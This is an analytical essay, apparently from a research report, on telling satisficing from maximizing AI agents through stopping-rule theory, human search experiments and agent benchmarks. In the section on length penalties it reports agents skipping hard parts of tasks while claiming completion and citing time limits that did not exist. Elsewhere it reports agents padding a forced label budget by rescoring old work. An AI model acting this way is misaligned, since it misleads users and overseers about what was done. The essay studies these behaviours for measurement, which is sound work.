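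A satisficer would show an elasticity near zero if it wrote to a standard and raised that standard only when told to. Zhou and Ackerman instead conclude that the preferences a model expresses in choices do not act as incentives when it works. If they are right, the promised outcomes never raised the stakes for the model, and a maximizer would also have shown an elasticity near zero.

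## Testing when an agent stops searching

House hunters, job seekers and AI agents with a search tool usually examine options one at a time and decide when to stop, rather than considering a single improvement at a stated cost. Each look has a cost. Simon designed his satisficer for this kind of search, but a maximizer that counts the cost of looking also stops at the first option above a certain value, which economists call its reservation level. To tell the two apart, a tester has to find out what changes the agent's stopping threshold.

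### Why stopping at "good enough" can be optimal

Dean's lecture notes *Search and Satisficing* (2017) derive the rule for a simple case. An agent knows how the values of the options are distributed, but learns the value of a particular option only by looking at it, at a cost *k*. It can always go back to an option it has already seen. Suppose the best option seen so far is worth *u*.

1. Start with the case where only one option is left. If the agent doesn't look, it keeps *u*. If it looks and finds something worse, it still keeps *u* but has paid *k*. If it finds something worth *x*, more than *u*, it gains x − u.
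2. The look is worthwhile if *k* is no greater than the expected gain, which is ∫ (x − u) f(x) dx over all values of *x* above *u*. Here *f* describes how likely each value is.
3. The expected gain shrinks as *u* rises, while *k* stays the same. At one value, u\*, the two are equal. The agent should look if its best find is below u\* and stop if it is above.
4. Now suppose two options are left. If the best find is below u\*, one more look pays for itself even if the agent then stops, so it should look. If the best find is above u\*, the agent would certainly stop after the next look, because its best find cannot get worse. It therefore faces the same choice as in step 3, and it should stop now.
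5. The same reasoning applies to three options, four options and so on, so u\* is the same however many are left.

For scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the chance that a look beats *u* is (100 − u)/100, and the average gain when it does is (100 − u)/2. The expected gain is the product, (100 − u)²/200. Setting this equal to *k* gives

u\* = 100 − √(200k)

A cost of 0.125 per look gives a reservation level of 95, a cost of 0.5 gives 90, and a cost of 2 gives 80.

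With plenty of options and a cost of 0.125 per look, an agent that stops at the first option scoring at least 95 needs 20 looks on average, which cost 2.5. Its final score averages 97.5, or 95 after costs. Holding out for 98 would raise the average score to 99 but take 50 looks, leaving 92.75 after costs. Settling for 90 would leave 93.75.

The proportional maximizer, which values every point at 1 unit, therefore takes the first score of 95 or more. Simon's satisficer with an aspiration level of 95 does the same. *BEACON* (2025) and *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) propose this rule for language models. Each answer counts as another look, and the model stops generating answers once its best one scores above a threshold.

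### What should move the stopping point

The optimal searcher calculates its stopping level from its circumstances, so a tester can shift that level by changing the circumstances. The table compares this searcher with a satisficer whose aspiration level stays at 95. Each later row differs from the first by one change in circumstances.

| Situation | Optimal searcher's level | Fixed satisficer's level |
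|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 100, 0.125 per look | 95 | 95 |
| Each look costs 0.5 | 90 | 95 |
| Each look costs 2 | 80 | 95 |
| Scores from 25 to 75 | 71.5 | 95, so it examines every option |
| Each point is worth ten times as much | 98.4 | 95 |
| 40 options instead of 10 | 95 | 95 |

Of the changes in the table, only a change in the number of options should leave both agents' stopping levels the same. This makes it a useful control, because an agent whose stopping level depends on the number of options fits neither description.

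A single search gives only a range for the level. If an agent looks again while holding 93 and stops when it finds 97, its level lies between the two. The tester therefore needs many searches under each set of conditions, and should record every option the agent saw as well as the one it took.

Some maximizers' levels move less than the proportional maximizer's. The next table shows the levels of several agents for scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. The maximizer with a jump gets all its value, 5 units, from reaching a score of 95.

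| Agent | 0.02 per look | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional maximizer | 98 | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| Capped maximizer | 94.6 | 92.9 | 88.8 | 79.4 |
| Maximizer with a jump at 95 | 95 | 95 | Does not search | Does not search |
| Simon's satisficer | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The curved maximizer resembles the proportional one, with levels of 97 and about 94 at the two lowest costs. The capped maximizer never holds out for more than 95, so it is hard to distinguish from the satisficer at very low costs, but higher costs separate them. The maximizer with a jump is the hardest to distinguish from the satisficer. Until it reaches 95, each look has a 5 percent chance of earning it 5 units, so a look is worth 0.25 units to it. It searches for a 95 at any cost below 0.25 and gives up at any higher cost. A tester who tried only costs of 0.02 and 0.125 would conclude that its aspiration level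 was fixed.

Another test uses sources whose scores are distributed differently. Sato and Shirakawa (2026), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, restate a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. Each unopened option gets its own reservation level, and the searcher opens the option with the highest level first. It stops when its best find beats every remaining level. Suppose that one source gives scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, another gives either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and a look at either costs 0.5. Both average 50, but their reservation levels are 90 and 99, respectively. If the best find so far is 95, a proportional maximizer should still try the second source, while a satisficer that accepts any score of at least 95 should stop.

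### Conditions on the rule

The number of options matters if the agent cannot return to earlier ones. In Simon's example, a house seller loses each offer he rejects. If offers were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each cost 0.125 to wait for, an optimal seller with one more offer to come would accept anything above 49.9. His threshold would rise to 62.3 with two offers to come, and to about 95 with a very large number. A tester who wants to use the number of options as a control must therefore let the agent return to options it has already found.

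The agent must also know the distribution, as Dean notes. If it doesn't, it also learns from each look what the remaining options are likely to be worth. That knowledge is more useful when many options remain, so searching longer in a larger set can be sensible. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* points out that no stopping rule performs well against every possible distribution, so there may be no single best rule to compare the agent with.

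Costs can depend on earlier decisions too. In *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026), the searcher pays in advance for the number of options it plans to consider, and pays again to change the plan. The best point to stop depends on how many options the searcher has already paid to consider. Someone who has paid in advance for ten house viewings has reason to keep looking longer than someone who pays for each viewing separately.

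Finally, the tester must know what the agent learns from each look at an option. Sato and Shirakawa study a searcher that learns only part of an option's value from a look. They prove that a single assumption about what the searcher learns can make every search pattern in their model optimal. They also warn that estimates of search costs and preferences are highly sensitive to the usual assumption that a look reveals the full value. In a test, each look should therefore show the option's full score.

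Even under these conditions, an agent whose level moves may still be a satisficer. Simon expected aspirations to rise where good options are plentiful, and Shinriki and colleagues examine satisficers that adjust an unattainable level in light of what they observe. Some satisficers also respond to cost. Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, tested a theory by the economist Charles Manski in which an agent knows only the lowest and highest possible pay-offs. The agent can pay a fee to ask whether any option reaches a level it chooses. To keep its greatest possible regret small, it sets the level halfway between the two bounds, updates the bounds after the answer, and asks again. The higher the fee, the fewer times it asks. With pay-offs between 0 and 100, it asks three questions if the fee is 10 and five if the fee is 2. If every answer is yes, its level ends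 at 87.5 with the higher fee and 96.9 with the lower one.

Hey and colleagues gave 100 such problems to each of 48 people. The aspiration levels people chose had a correlation of 0.54 with the theoretical ones, though people put too much weight on the upper bound. They followed the theory less well in deciding whether to search at all, accepting the default without asking any questions in about half of the problems, while the theory recommends doing so in 17.5 percent. If a lower search cost raises an agent's aspiration level, a tester can rule out a fixed level, but not one that the agent sets based on the search cost.

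### An experiment with sums

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) ran the best-known experiment on reservation levels, reported in *Search and Satisficing*. They asked students at New York University to choose among sums of money, each written in words as a calculation, such as "four plus eight minus four". Students received the value of the sum they chose, so the researchers knew which option was best, but the students had to work it out. The six treatments combined screens of 10, 20 or 40 options with calculations of either three or seven additions and subtractions. The values averaged about $4 and never exceeded $35, and the instructions included a graph of their distribution.

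In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students missed the best option in almost 38 percent of rounds and lost $3.12 a round on average. Final choices like these are compatible with almost any account of how someone searched, so the researchers ran a second version, with 76 students and 1,066 rounds, that recorded provisional choices. Students could select an option at any time and change it as often as they liked within 120 seconds. The computer then picked a random moment and paid for whatever the student had selected at that moment, so it made sense for students to always have their best find so far selected.

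The provisional choices showed that most students evaluated options one by one. For nearly 70 percent of the students, more than nine in ten changes were to a more valuable option. Caplin and colleagues then estimated reservation levels for the 68 students whose changes were clearly better than random clicking. A student who later changed their selection was counted as having continued to search, and one who submitted an option that was not the best on the screen was counted as having stopped. The researchers assumed that all students in a treatment shared one reservation level, with some random variation, and looked for the level that best separated decisions to continue from decisions to stop.

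| Options on the screen | Three operations each | Seven operations each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly described between 78 and 90 percent of the decisions to stop or continue, depending on the treatment, compared with 50 percent for an agent that decided at random. A self-imposed time limit would not explain the results, because students who found a valuable option first stopped quickly, while those who changed their selection most often took longest. Arithmetic mistakes would not explain them either. The researchers simulated students who examined every option but miscalculated some values, and these missed the best of 40 complex options in 44 percent of rounds, compared with 81 percent for real students.

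The levels fell as the sums became more complex. An optimal searcher's level should also fall, since more complex sums take more effort to work out. But two other predictions of optimal search failed.

The levels rose with the number of options, although they should have stayed the same. In the ordinary version of the task, the estimated level for simple sums was $10.05 with ten options and $16.38 with forty. For values distributed like these, with an average of $4, the optimal level is about 4 × ln(4/k) dollars, where k is the cost of each look in dollars. A level of $10.05 would be optimal if each look cost 32 cents, and a level of $16.38 if it cost 7 cents. The sums were equally difficult, so the cost of a look should have been about the same.

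The levels also did not decline over time. In the version with provisional choices, the random moment was more likely to come early than late. The longer a student searched, the smaller the chance that a new find would affect the payment, so an optimal searcher would have gradually lowered its level. Caplin and colleagues found that a declining level fitted the choices worse than a constant one. Of the relevant observations, 32 percent contradicted a declining level, compared with 24 percent for a constant level.

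Caplin and colleagues concluded that their students may have been satisficing for Simon's reason, using a rule of thumb that works well enough in many situations instead of calculating the best rule for each. They suggest that people usually don't know what is available and search longer in larger sets to find out. The students may have brought this habit into the laboratory even though the instructions gave the distribution.

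This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is narrower than the title suggests. An optimal searcher also searches one by one and stops above a certain level, so only the failed predictions favour satisficing over optimal search. The results also contradict a single fixed aspiration level, since the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest. They are consistent with a satisficer that raises its standard when it sees a longer list.

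Some of the estimates rest on few observations. With ten simple sums, students chose the best option in 89 percent of 123 rounds, so the researchers could detect early stopping in at most 14. The shared level also hides differences between people, since a fixed level described some students very poorly.

AI agents have not shown the same tendency to search more in larger sets. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested language models acting for simulated customers who wanted particular dishes and amenities at the lowest price, and varied the number of restaurants in the first set of search results from 3 to 100. Most models contacted only a few restaurants regardless of the list's length, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew. But customers got worse deals from longer lists. Their total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers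 suspect that the models contacted more unsuitable restaurants and then accepted early offers too readily. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to check the quality of an agent's choices before interpreting a constant amount of search, even when it looks like the unchanged stopping point that both optimal search and a fixed aspiration level imply.

### Agents that ignore what they find

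An agent may also decide in advance how many options to examine. Once the search begins, neither the cost of looking nor the value of what it finds affects when it stops. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, compares this rule with satisficing. A satisficer should be more likely to stop after a good find, and should buy the last item it looked at unless it has looked at everything. An agent with a fixed number of looks may go back and buy an earlier item.

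Dean's example uses the browsing records of 152,000 people, some of whom bought books online. Buyers chose the cheapest store only 63 percent of the time. Some bought from a store other than the last one they had visited, and seeing a low price did not make them more likely to stop. A model in which shoppers check a fixed number of stores therefore described them better than satisficing did. The comparison is weak because Dean had to use other recent purchases to estimate prices at stores where people did not buy, and he says the data had little statistical power.

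The same problem arises with language models. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the study of tool-using agents whose stopping point moved with their budget, tested whether agents stop because of what they find. The agents used a tool that searched ten paragraphs to answer questions that required combining two facts. The tool worked normally in some runs, but in others the researchers replaced its results with irrelevant paragraphs throughout, only at the start, or from the third result onwards. At each step, they asked the agent on a separate copy of the conversation whether the latest result was useful.

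The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time, yet most kept using it. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B stopped and answered on only 1 of 292 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on only 1 of 284, although it answered 114 of those 284 correctly when the researchers made it answer at that point.

Success scores could not show why an agent stopped searching. In one condition, the prompt told the agent that it had eight actions and that an unanswered question would count as wrong. In another, the software around the agent removed the search tool after five useless results in a row. Qwen3-8B answered 46.4 percent of questions correctly in the first condition and 47.4 percent in the second, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.2 and 32.8 percent. But when the researchers doubled the budget, it became clear that agents that knew their budget mostly stopped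 because the deadline was near. The table shows the results when the tool failed throughout, with the eight-action budget first.

| Model told its budget | Typical action at which it answered | Tool calls per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8th, then 16th | 6.8, then 13.4 | 9.0%, then 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8th, then 16th | 7.0, then 14.4 | 5.7%, then 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8th, then 16th | 5.8, then 12.0 | 20.3%, then 18.3% |
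| Qwen3-32B | 6th, then 7th | 4.6, then 6.7 | 33.0%, then 34.7% |

When the software removed the tool after five useless results, the typical answering point was the same under both budgets.

An agent that moves to the sixteenth action may still be responding to its finds. Simon's satisficer would also keep looking if nothing met its standard, and take the best it had when it ran out of actions. So would an optimal searcher that could call the tool for free and thought it might recover. To tell these possibilities apart, the tester needs to compare agents that have searched for the same amount of time but found different things.

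### Comparing searches at the same step

When a tool fails from the start, an agent that has seen more failures has also been searching longer. So if an agent answers more often after four or five failed results than after one or two, that doesn't show it is responding to the failures. A simulated agent that always answers at the sixth action scored +0.5 on this comparison, even though it ignores its results.

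Their alternative, the time-matched contrast, compares runs at the same step. For example, after four results, it compares runs in which the agent judged all four useless with runs in which it judged the latest useless but had found a useful one earlier. The contrast is the probability of answering in the first group minus the probability in the second, averaged over decisions after three to six results. It is zero for an agent that decides based only on the time elapsed or the deadline, positive for one that gives up because useless results have accumulated, and negative for one that answers because it found something useful earlier.

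For the four open models, the contrast ranged from −0.11 to −0.02 without help and from −0.20 to 0.00 when the prompt stated the budget. It was at least +0.33 when the software enforced the rule. Qwen3-32B shows why the comparison has to be matched by step. With its budget stated, its answer rate was 0.32 higher after four or five failures than after one or two, but at the same step it answered just as often whether or not it had found something useful earlier. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the failures without any help, and it scored +0.12 on a similar contrast.

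A negative contrast is ambiguous as a test for satisficing, because a satisficer that had already found enough evidence would also be more likely to answer than one that had found nothing. When the researchers separated the two influences, an earlier useful result changed the unaided models' chance of answering by between −4 and +8 percentage points. These effects are small, but they cover only decisions made just after a useless result, so they exclude cases where an agent found enough and answered immediately. To look for an aspiration level, a tester would need to vary how good the useful results were and record whether the agent stopped right after them.

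### Putting a price on each look

An optimal searcher has little reason to stop early if searching carries no penalty, so the experiment also included one. The prompt instructed the agent to maximize its total points, with 1 point for a correct answer and a deduction of 0.05 points for each tool call.

Stating the price had little effect on the three smaller models. They still answered mostly at the deadline, and their scores after costs were within about 0.01 points of their scores when only the budget was stated. Even when searching was free, with no stated budget or price, these models did better to stop after five useless results. Answering immediately succeeded 15 to 17 percent of the time, while carrying on succeeded at most 7 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B's stopping followed its judgments slightly when the price was stated, with a contrast of +0.09, but the effect was no longer clear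 when the researchers compared runs on the same question.

Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more strongly. With the price stated, it answered 98.5 percent of the questions on which the tool failed throughout, typically at the seventh action. Its overall success rate rose from 51.8 to 66.3 percent. But its contrast was +0.01, so it was no more likely to answer after a long run of failures than after a shorter one at the same step. The prompt also stated the budget, and the experiment did not test this model with the budget alone, so the improvement may not have come from the price.

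The price had little effect on the smaller models, and the other results suggest that they were simply waiting for the deadline. A tester who looked only at the price effect might mistake them for satisficers with a fixed standard. The experiment also used only one price, but tracing a reservation level requires several, along with options of different quality.

In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), even small language models could weigh uncertainty against the reward lost by searching in a toy task, but they struggled to do so unaided in more realistic tasks. In the toy task, one of several boxes contains a prize, and the agent can check a box or guess. Each check multiplies the eventual reward by a fixed factor below 1. The best policy is to guess as soon as the probability that one box holds the prize exceeds that factor, so the agent should be more certain before guessing when the factor is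 0.9 than when it is 0.6.

In realistic tasks, an agent may not be able to tell what another search is worth. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) ran language models repeatedly from the same starting point, with and without permission to search further. On one set of 400 questions, searching raised the success rate from 69.4 to 73.6 percent and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. If a correct answer is worth 1 unit and a thousand tokens cost 0.005, the extra tokens cost about 0.029 per question and the gain is worth 0.042. At twice the token price, the extra tokens cost 0.058, which exceeds the gain. A maximizer that could not tell the questions apart would therefore search on every question at the lower price and on none at the higher one.

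In a larger set, the benefit of searching varied between questions with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, but the prediction methods that Ning and colleagues tried explained less than 2 percent of this variation. An agent that searches equally long on every question may therefore be a maximizer that can't predict where searching will help more, rather than a satisficer or an agent that ignores what it finds. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by drawing the options from a distribution described in the instructions, as Caplin and colleagues did, so that the agent can calculate the expected benefit of another look.

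## Ruling out other reasons for stopping early

An agent can stop at level 95 without having 95 as its standard. It may believe that nothing better is available, be unable to do better, or have been trained to keep its work short. It may also be following a tradeoff rate given in its instructions. Or its answers may be so erratic that the tester can't detect that it would give up a little to do better. Any of these can make a maximizer look like a satisficer, and each needs its own check.

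### Belief that no gain is left

The cost a maximizer will accept for more work depends on how likely it thinks the work is to help. Suppose the proportional maximizer has a result at level 95, and another round of work might raise it to 99. If it is sure the work will succeed, it accepts a cost of up to 4 units. If it thinks the chance of success is 2 percent, it accepts at most 0.08 units, so it refuses a cost of even 0.1.

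In an experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to discover the preferences of a hidden judge. Claude wrote instructions for a smaller model that composed poems, then sent batches of those poems to the judge for scoring. Each score used up one label from a fixed budget, and Claude decided when to submit its final instructions. With larger budgets, Claude used more labels but a smaller share of the budget.

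In one version, with 10,000 labels, the software answered every submission with a message to work harder and keep improving. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually said that it had run out of useful ideas or that its submission was already the best possible. On average, it still had more than half of its labels left. The same model scored higher with the same budget when the researchers changed the set-up, so better instructions existed.

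One change was to tell the agent that the task was learnable and that scores of around 9 on the judge's scale were possible. With a budget of 1,000 labels, this raised the final scores but not the number of labels used. The same information raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalized scale. In runs with 10,000 labels and a longer prompt that also gave search advice, the agent used about 1.3 times as many tokens. It was thinking harder about each label, so counting only labels would have missed the extra effort.

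The improvement doesn't show which kind of agent this is. A maximizer should try harder when it learns that more gain is available, but a satisficer could adopt 9 as its new aspiration level and so try harder too.

In a more informative change, the software replaced the agent with a fresh copy each time it submitted. The copy received the saved submission, a summary and all the earlier results. The search then went on for much longer and reached some of the highest scores. If the first submission had met a fixed standard, a fresh copy of the same model should have submitted it again straight away. The stopping point therefore seems to have depended on the long conversation, perhaps because the agent had convinced itself that no ideas were left.

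Forcing an agent to use up its budget is a poor substitute for this check. When the researchers told agents that the final evaluation would unlock only after they used 95 percent of their labels, the agents used up the rest by rescoring old instructions in very large batches.

To interpret an early stop, a tester therefore needs to measure what the agent believes about further gains:

1. Just before the agent stops, ask it on a separate copy of the conversation how likely a fixed amount of extra work is to improve the result.
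2. In a random sample of runs, make the agent do that work.
3. Compare its estimates with how often the result improved.

*BAGEN* (2026) shows that such estimates can be informative. Language models predicted at every turn whether they could still complete their task. Stopping whenever a model predicted failure would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models tended to recognize failure late and remain too optimistic, whereas the agents in the poem experiment were too pessimistic about further gains. A tester therefore can't assume the error always goes in one direction.

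An agent may also stop early because it wrongly believes it has met the target. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build a whole software repository, Qwen3-Thinking declared the job finished within 100 turns on 49 percent of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The paper attributes the early finishes to overconfidence. A satisficer that overrated its work would stop early, and so would a maximizer that thought its work was perfect.

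Even an accurate belief about what further work will achieve may not affect when an agent stops. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested telling agents that they could answer without evidence. Qwen3-8B then stopped earlier, but indiscriminately. On questions where the search tool would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real results 55 percent of the time. A tester should therefore check that agents stop more often when they expect less from further work.

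### Training that penalizes length

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and some of them reduce the reward for long answers. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, give the exact rule they used for a small coding agent. A successful attempt that uses *n* tokens earns

R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N

Here *N* is the number of tokens allowed without penalty, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A failed attempt gets no reward, however short it is.

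Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent has a 90 percent chance of success if it uses exactly its free allowance. Using twice as many tokens would raise that chance to 95 percent but lower the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × ln 2), or about 0.88. Training would therefore favour stopping at 90 percent, even though the reward doesn't define 90 percent as good enough.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a penalty on an agent that looks for bugs in programs. They subtracted 0.6 from the reward of successful attempts that were unusually long. When they kept the penalty on throughout training, the agent's typical response eventually shrank from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, and its typical number of turns fell from 10 to 7. The share of faulty programs it broke fell from 62.3 to 59.1 percent. Without length control, the typical number of turns stayed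 at 9. A length penalty can therefore make an agent stop early enough to reduce its success, so Deng and colleagues switched theirs on and off during training.

Commercial models may have learned a similar habit. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. On large, loosely specified tasks, the agents often skipped parts of the work but reported they had finished. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted immediately that they had not. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, they sometimes cited time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt has also seen agents check an explicit stopping condition, find it unmet, and stop anyway, although they could have made more progress.

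These observations come from one person, Greenblatt, who notes that he gives agents unusually long and difficult tasks. Newer models have since replaced the two he described. He expected unjustified early stopping to improve considerably within a year.

Greenblatt has suggested several causes:

- **Penalties in training.** Penalties for length, time or cost may have taught agents to finish sooner than users want.
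- **Limited context.** An agent can take in only a certain amount of text at once, and may have learned to finish before it runs out of room. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its limit of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6, with a limit of a million, tended to stop after roughly 500,000 to 700,000.
- **Training against endless loops.** An agent that has learned not to repeat itself may leave whenever it seems to be stuck.
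- **Misleading notes.** One agent may write that a project is complete, and later agents may believe it.
- **Chance.** A single decision to stop ends the run, while a decision to be more thorough has a much smaller effect.

Chance alone can produce a lot of early stopping. If an agent has 100 opportunities to stop and a 1 percent chance at each of wrongly deciding that it has finished, it will stop early in about 63 percent of runs. Greenblatt doubted that this was the main cause, because he had not seen agents being unreasonably thorough, and they stopped early even when he told them to be thorough. A tester can distinguish random errors from a fixed aspiration level by comparing the levels of success at which runs stop. Random errors scatter the stops over many levels, whereas a fixed aspiration level should make them cluster just above one level.

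Others have noticed the opposite tendency, in which models carry on when they could stop. One user told Opus 4.6 that he would run a program himself, and the model prepared to launch it anyway. *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that coding agents often continue long after making the correct change. They spend 48 to 63 percent of these later steps checking their work and another 15 to 29 percent exploring, and in most settings they rarely edit the code again. Such agents may be seeking certainty rather than a better result. Neither aim explains why the overshooting agents in BioBlue moved further from their targets.

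The early stopping Greenblatt observed doesn't imply that satisficers might be more natural than maximizers, although one reader took it as a sign of this. A satisficer stops because an option meets its standard, but these agents stopped before meeting the user's standard. They could have had lower standards of their own, but then they should have stopped at a similar quality of work however much context they had used, and Greenblatt's observations suggest that context made a difference. If a length penalty caused the early stopping, the agents were behaving as training would shape a cost-sensitive maximizer to behave.

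The parts they skipped were typically the harder ones, where mistakes were likely and a program could not easily check the result. An agent that wanted to appear successful with little effort would skip the same parts, and the Redwood Research article favours an explanation of this kind.

A tester can check for a learned habit of stopping early by giving the same half-finished work to one agent in a fresh conversation and another in a nearly full one. If the agents share a fixed aspiration level, both should stop at the same quality. A developer can also compare two versions of a model that differ only in the length penalty used in training.

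### Lack of skill

An agent may stop at 95 because it can't find a way to reach 96. EconEvals (Fish et al.) addresses this problem by pairing each litmus score, which measures how a model balances conflicting goals, with two other scores. A competency score measures how well the model pursues a single goal in the same or a very similar task, and a reliability score measures how consistent its choices are.

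In one litmus test, a model assigns four workers to tasks over 30 periods. It has to balance the company's revenue against equal pay, and the prompt doesn't specify how much each goal matters. A litmus score near 0 means the model favoured equality, and a score near 1 means it favoured revenue. For the competency score, the model does the job again, first with revenue as its only goal and then with only equal pay. The table gives the results for five of the 16 models.

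| Model | Litmus score | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was much worse than the other models at pursuing either goal alone, so its litmus score of 0.33 may reflect poor execution rather than a compromise between the two goals. Claude 4.1 Opus had the skill, but its average is misleading because every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. Similarly, an agent that finished half of its runs at 90 and half at 100 would average 95 without ever aiming for 95.

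A test for satisficing can use the same approach. In one version, the agent's only goal is to reach the highest possible level, regardless of cost. If it still stops at 95, its stopping point in the main test is not evidence of a standard. In another version, the prompt gives a value for each point and a cost for each step, and asks the agent to maximize total value minus total cost. An agent that fails this version can't work out where a maximizer should stop, so its stopping point in the main test may be an error.

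Skill doesn't explain every difference in how much agents search. In another EconEvals task, models had 100 attempts to find the best equipment to buy, and the prompt stressed that thorough exploration was critical. Newer reasoning models generally tried a larger share of distinct purchase plans than older models. Fish and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much a model explored and how well it scored, so they regard exploration as a tendency separate from skill.

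An agent may also lack the skill to stop. When Kim and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3.5-4B in an elaborate software framework that required a special action to finish, about 96 percent of its runs continued to the turn limit. In a simpler framework, where any reply without a tool call ended the run, its success rate rose from 8.3 to 37.2 percent. A larger model solved 66.5 percent of tasks in both frameworks. A tester who used only the elaborate framework might have concluded that the small model was never satisfied, when it had often failed to submit its work.

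Kim and colleagues call some of their trained agent's failures "satisficing." In these runs, the agent understood the task and found the right files, but after 80 or more steps it submitted a solution it had acknowledged was incomplete, often after deciding that the task was too hard. Simon's satisficer might do this after lowering its aspiration level, but so might a maximizer that thought success was too unlikely to justify more work. To distinguish them, a tester could wait until the agent is about to give up, then provide a hint that makes the task easier. The maximizer should resume work if the hint makes success likely enough, while a satisficer that has accepted the incomplete solution has no reason to.

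### Obedience to a price in the prompt

When a prompt states a price, an agent's choices may reflect the user's preferences instead of its own. Fish and colleagues tested this directly, although their aim was to measure competency. They asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. Without further guidance, GPT-5's choices implied an annual interest rate of 4.9 percent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's implied 11.3 percent. They then added the user's interest rate to the prompt and varied it from 1 to 20 percent. Both models followed the stated rate almost perfectly. Accuracy across the 15 models tested ranged from 94 to 100 percent, even though the two options were worth nearly the same to the user.

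A tester who wrote a rate of 8 percent into the prompt would therefore have measured about 8 percent for both models and missed the difference between them. Suppose the prompt in the running example says that each point is worth 1 unit to the user. An obedient agent will spend up to 5 units to go from 90 to 95, like the proportional maximizer, whatever it would have done without that sentence. If the tester changes the stated value to 0.2 units, the agent's limit falls to 1. When the limit follows the stated value this closely, the tester has measured the agent's ability to follow instructions. A sentence such as "95 is good enough" causes the same problem, because it can make a maximizer of the user's satisfaction stop at 95.

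Reusens and colleagues also asked models to choose on a user's behalf after showing them examples of the user's earlier hotel bookings. The models were willing to pay more when the examples were expensive and less when they were cheap. A model given neither a price nor such examples may still be guessing what a typical user would want.

Less relevant details, such as the user's name, seem to matter less. When Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names, the implied interest rates of six models hardly changed, and differences between models accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation. A stable default helps predict what a model will do when nobody states a tradeoff rate, but it could still be a stable guess about users.

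Costs that arise from the task itself, such as extra steps, are less open to this objection than costs described in the prompt. But an agent may still save steps because it thinks the user is in a hurry. Greenblatt found that agents used budgets as an excuse to stop, so he suggests setting budgets higher than one would like and avoiding any hint of time pressure. A tester can tell the agent that the task is urgent, tell it that the user can wait, or leave time out of the prompt, and compare where the agent stops. If the stopping point changes, it depends at least partly on what the agent thinks the user wants.

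### Noise

The remaining possibility is that the agent does value further success, but its answers are too erratic for the tester to notice. A common model of noisy choice gives the probability that an agent accepts an offer as

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w − p)/s))

Here *w* is the agent's willingness to pay, *p* is the price and *s* is the scale of the noise. An agent with little noise accepts almost every offer priced below *w* and refuses almost every offer above it. With more noise, the probability of accepting falls gradually as the price rises.

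Suppose the scale is 2 and the price is 1. An agent that places no value on an improvement still accepts it 38 percent of the time. The curved maximizer values the step from 95 to 99 at 2.2 units, so it accepts 65 percent of the time. To tell whether an acceptance rate differs from the 38 percent expected at zero, the tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × P₀(1 − P₀) / (P₁ − P₀)²

independent trials. P₀ is the acceptance rate of an agent with no willingness to pay, and P₁ is the rate of the agent that the tester wants to detect. The value 1.96 gives a two-sided test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

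| Offer to the curved maximizer | Willingness to pay | Accepts at a price of 1 | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 95 to 99 | 2.2 | 64.6% | 7.85 × 0.235 / 0.268² ≈ 26 |
| From 99 to 100 | 0.3 | 41.3% | 7.85 × 0.235 / 0.0358² ≈ 1,440 |

The second offer requires about 55 times as many trials because the difference in acceptance rates is only 3.6 percentage points. If the tester stopped after 26 trials, the curved maximizer would probably look like an agent that had reached its target at 99.

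These figures assume that the tester knows the scale of the noise. If the tester has to estimate the 38 percent rate from control offers that have no value to the agent, telling 0 from 0.3 takes about 2,900 offers of each kind. The trials must also be independent. Many experiments set a language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Repeating a prompt then gives almost no new information, so the tester has to vary the offers.

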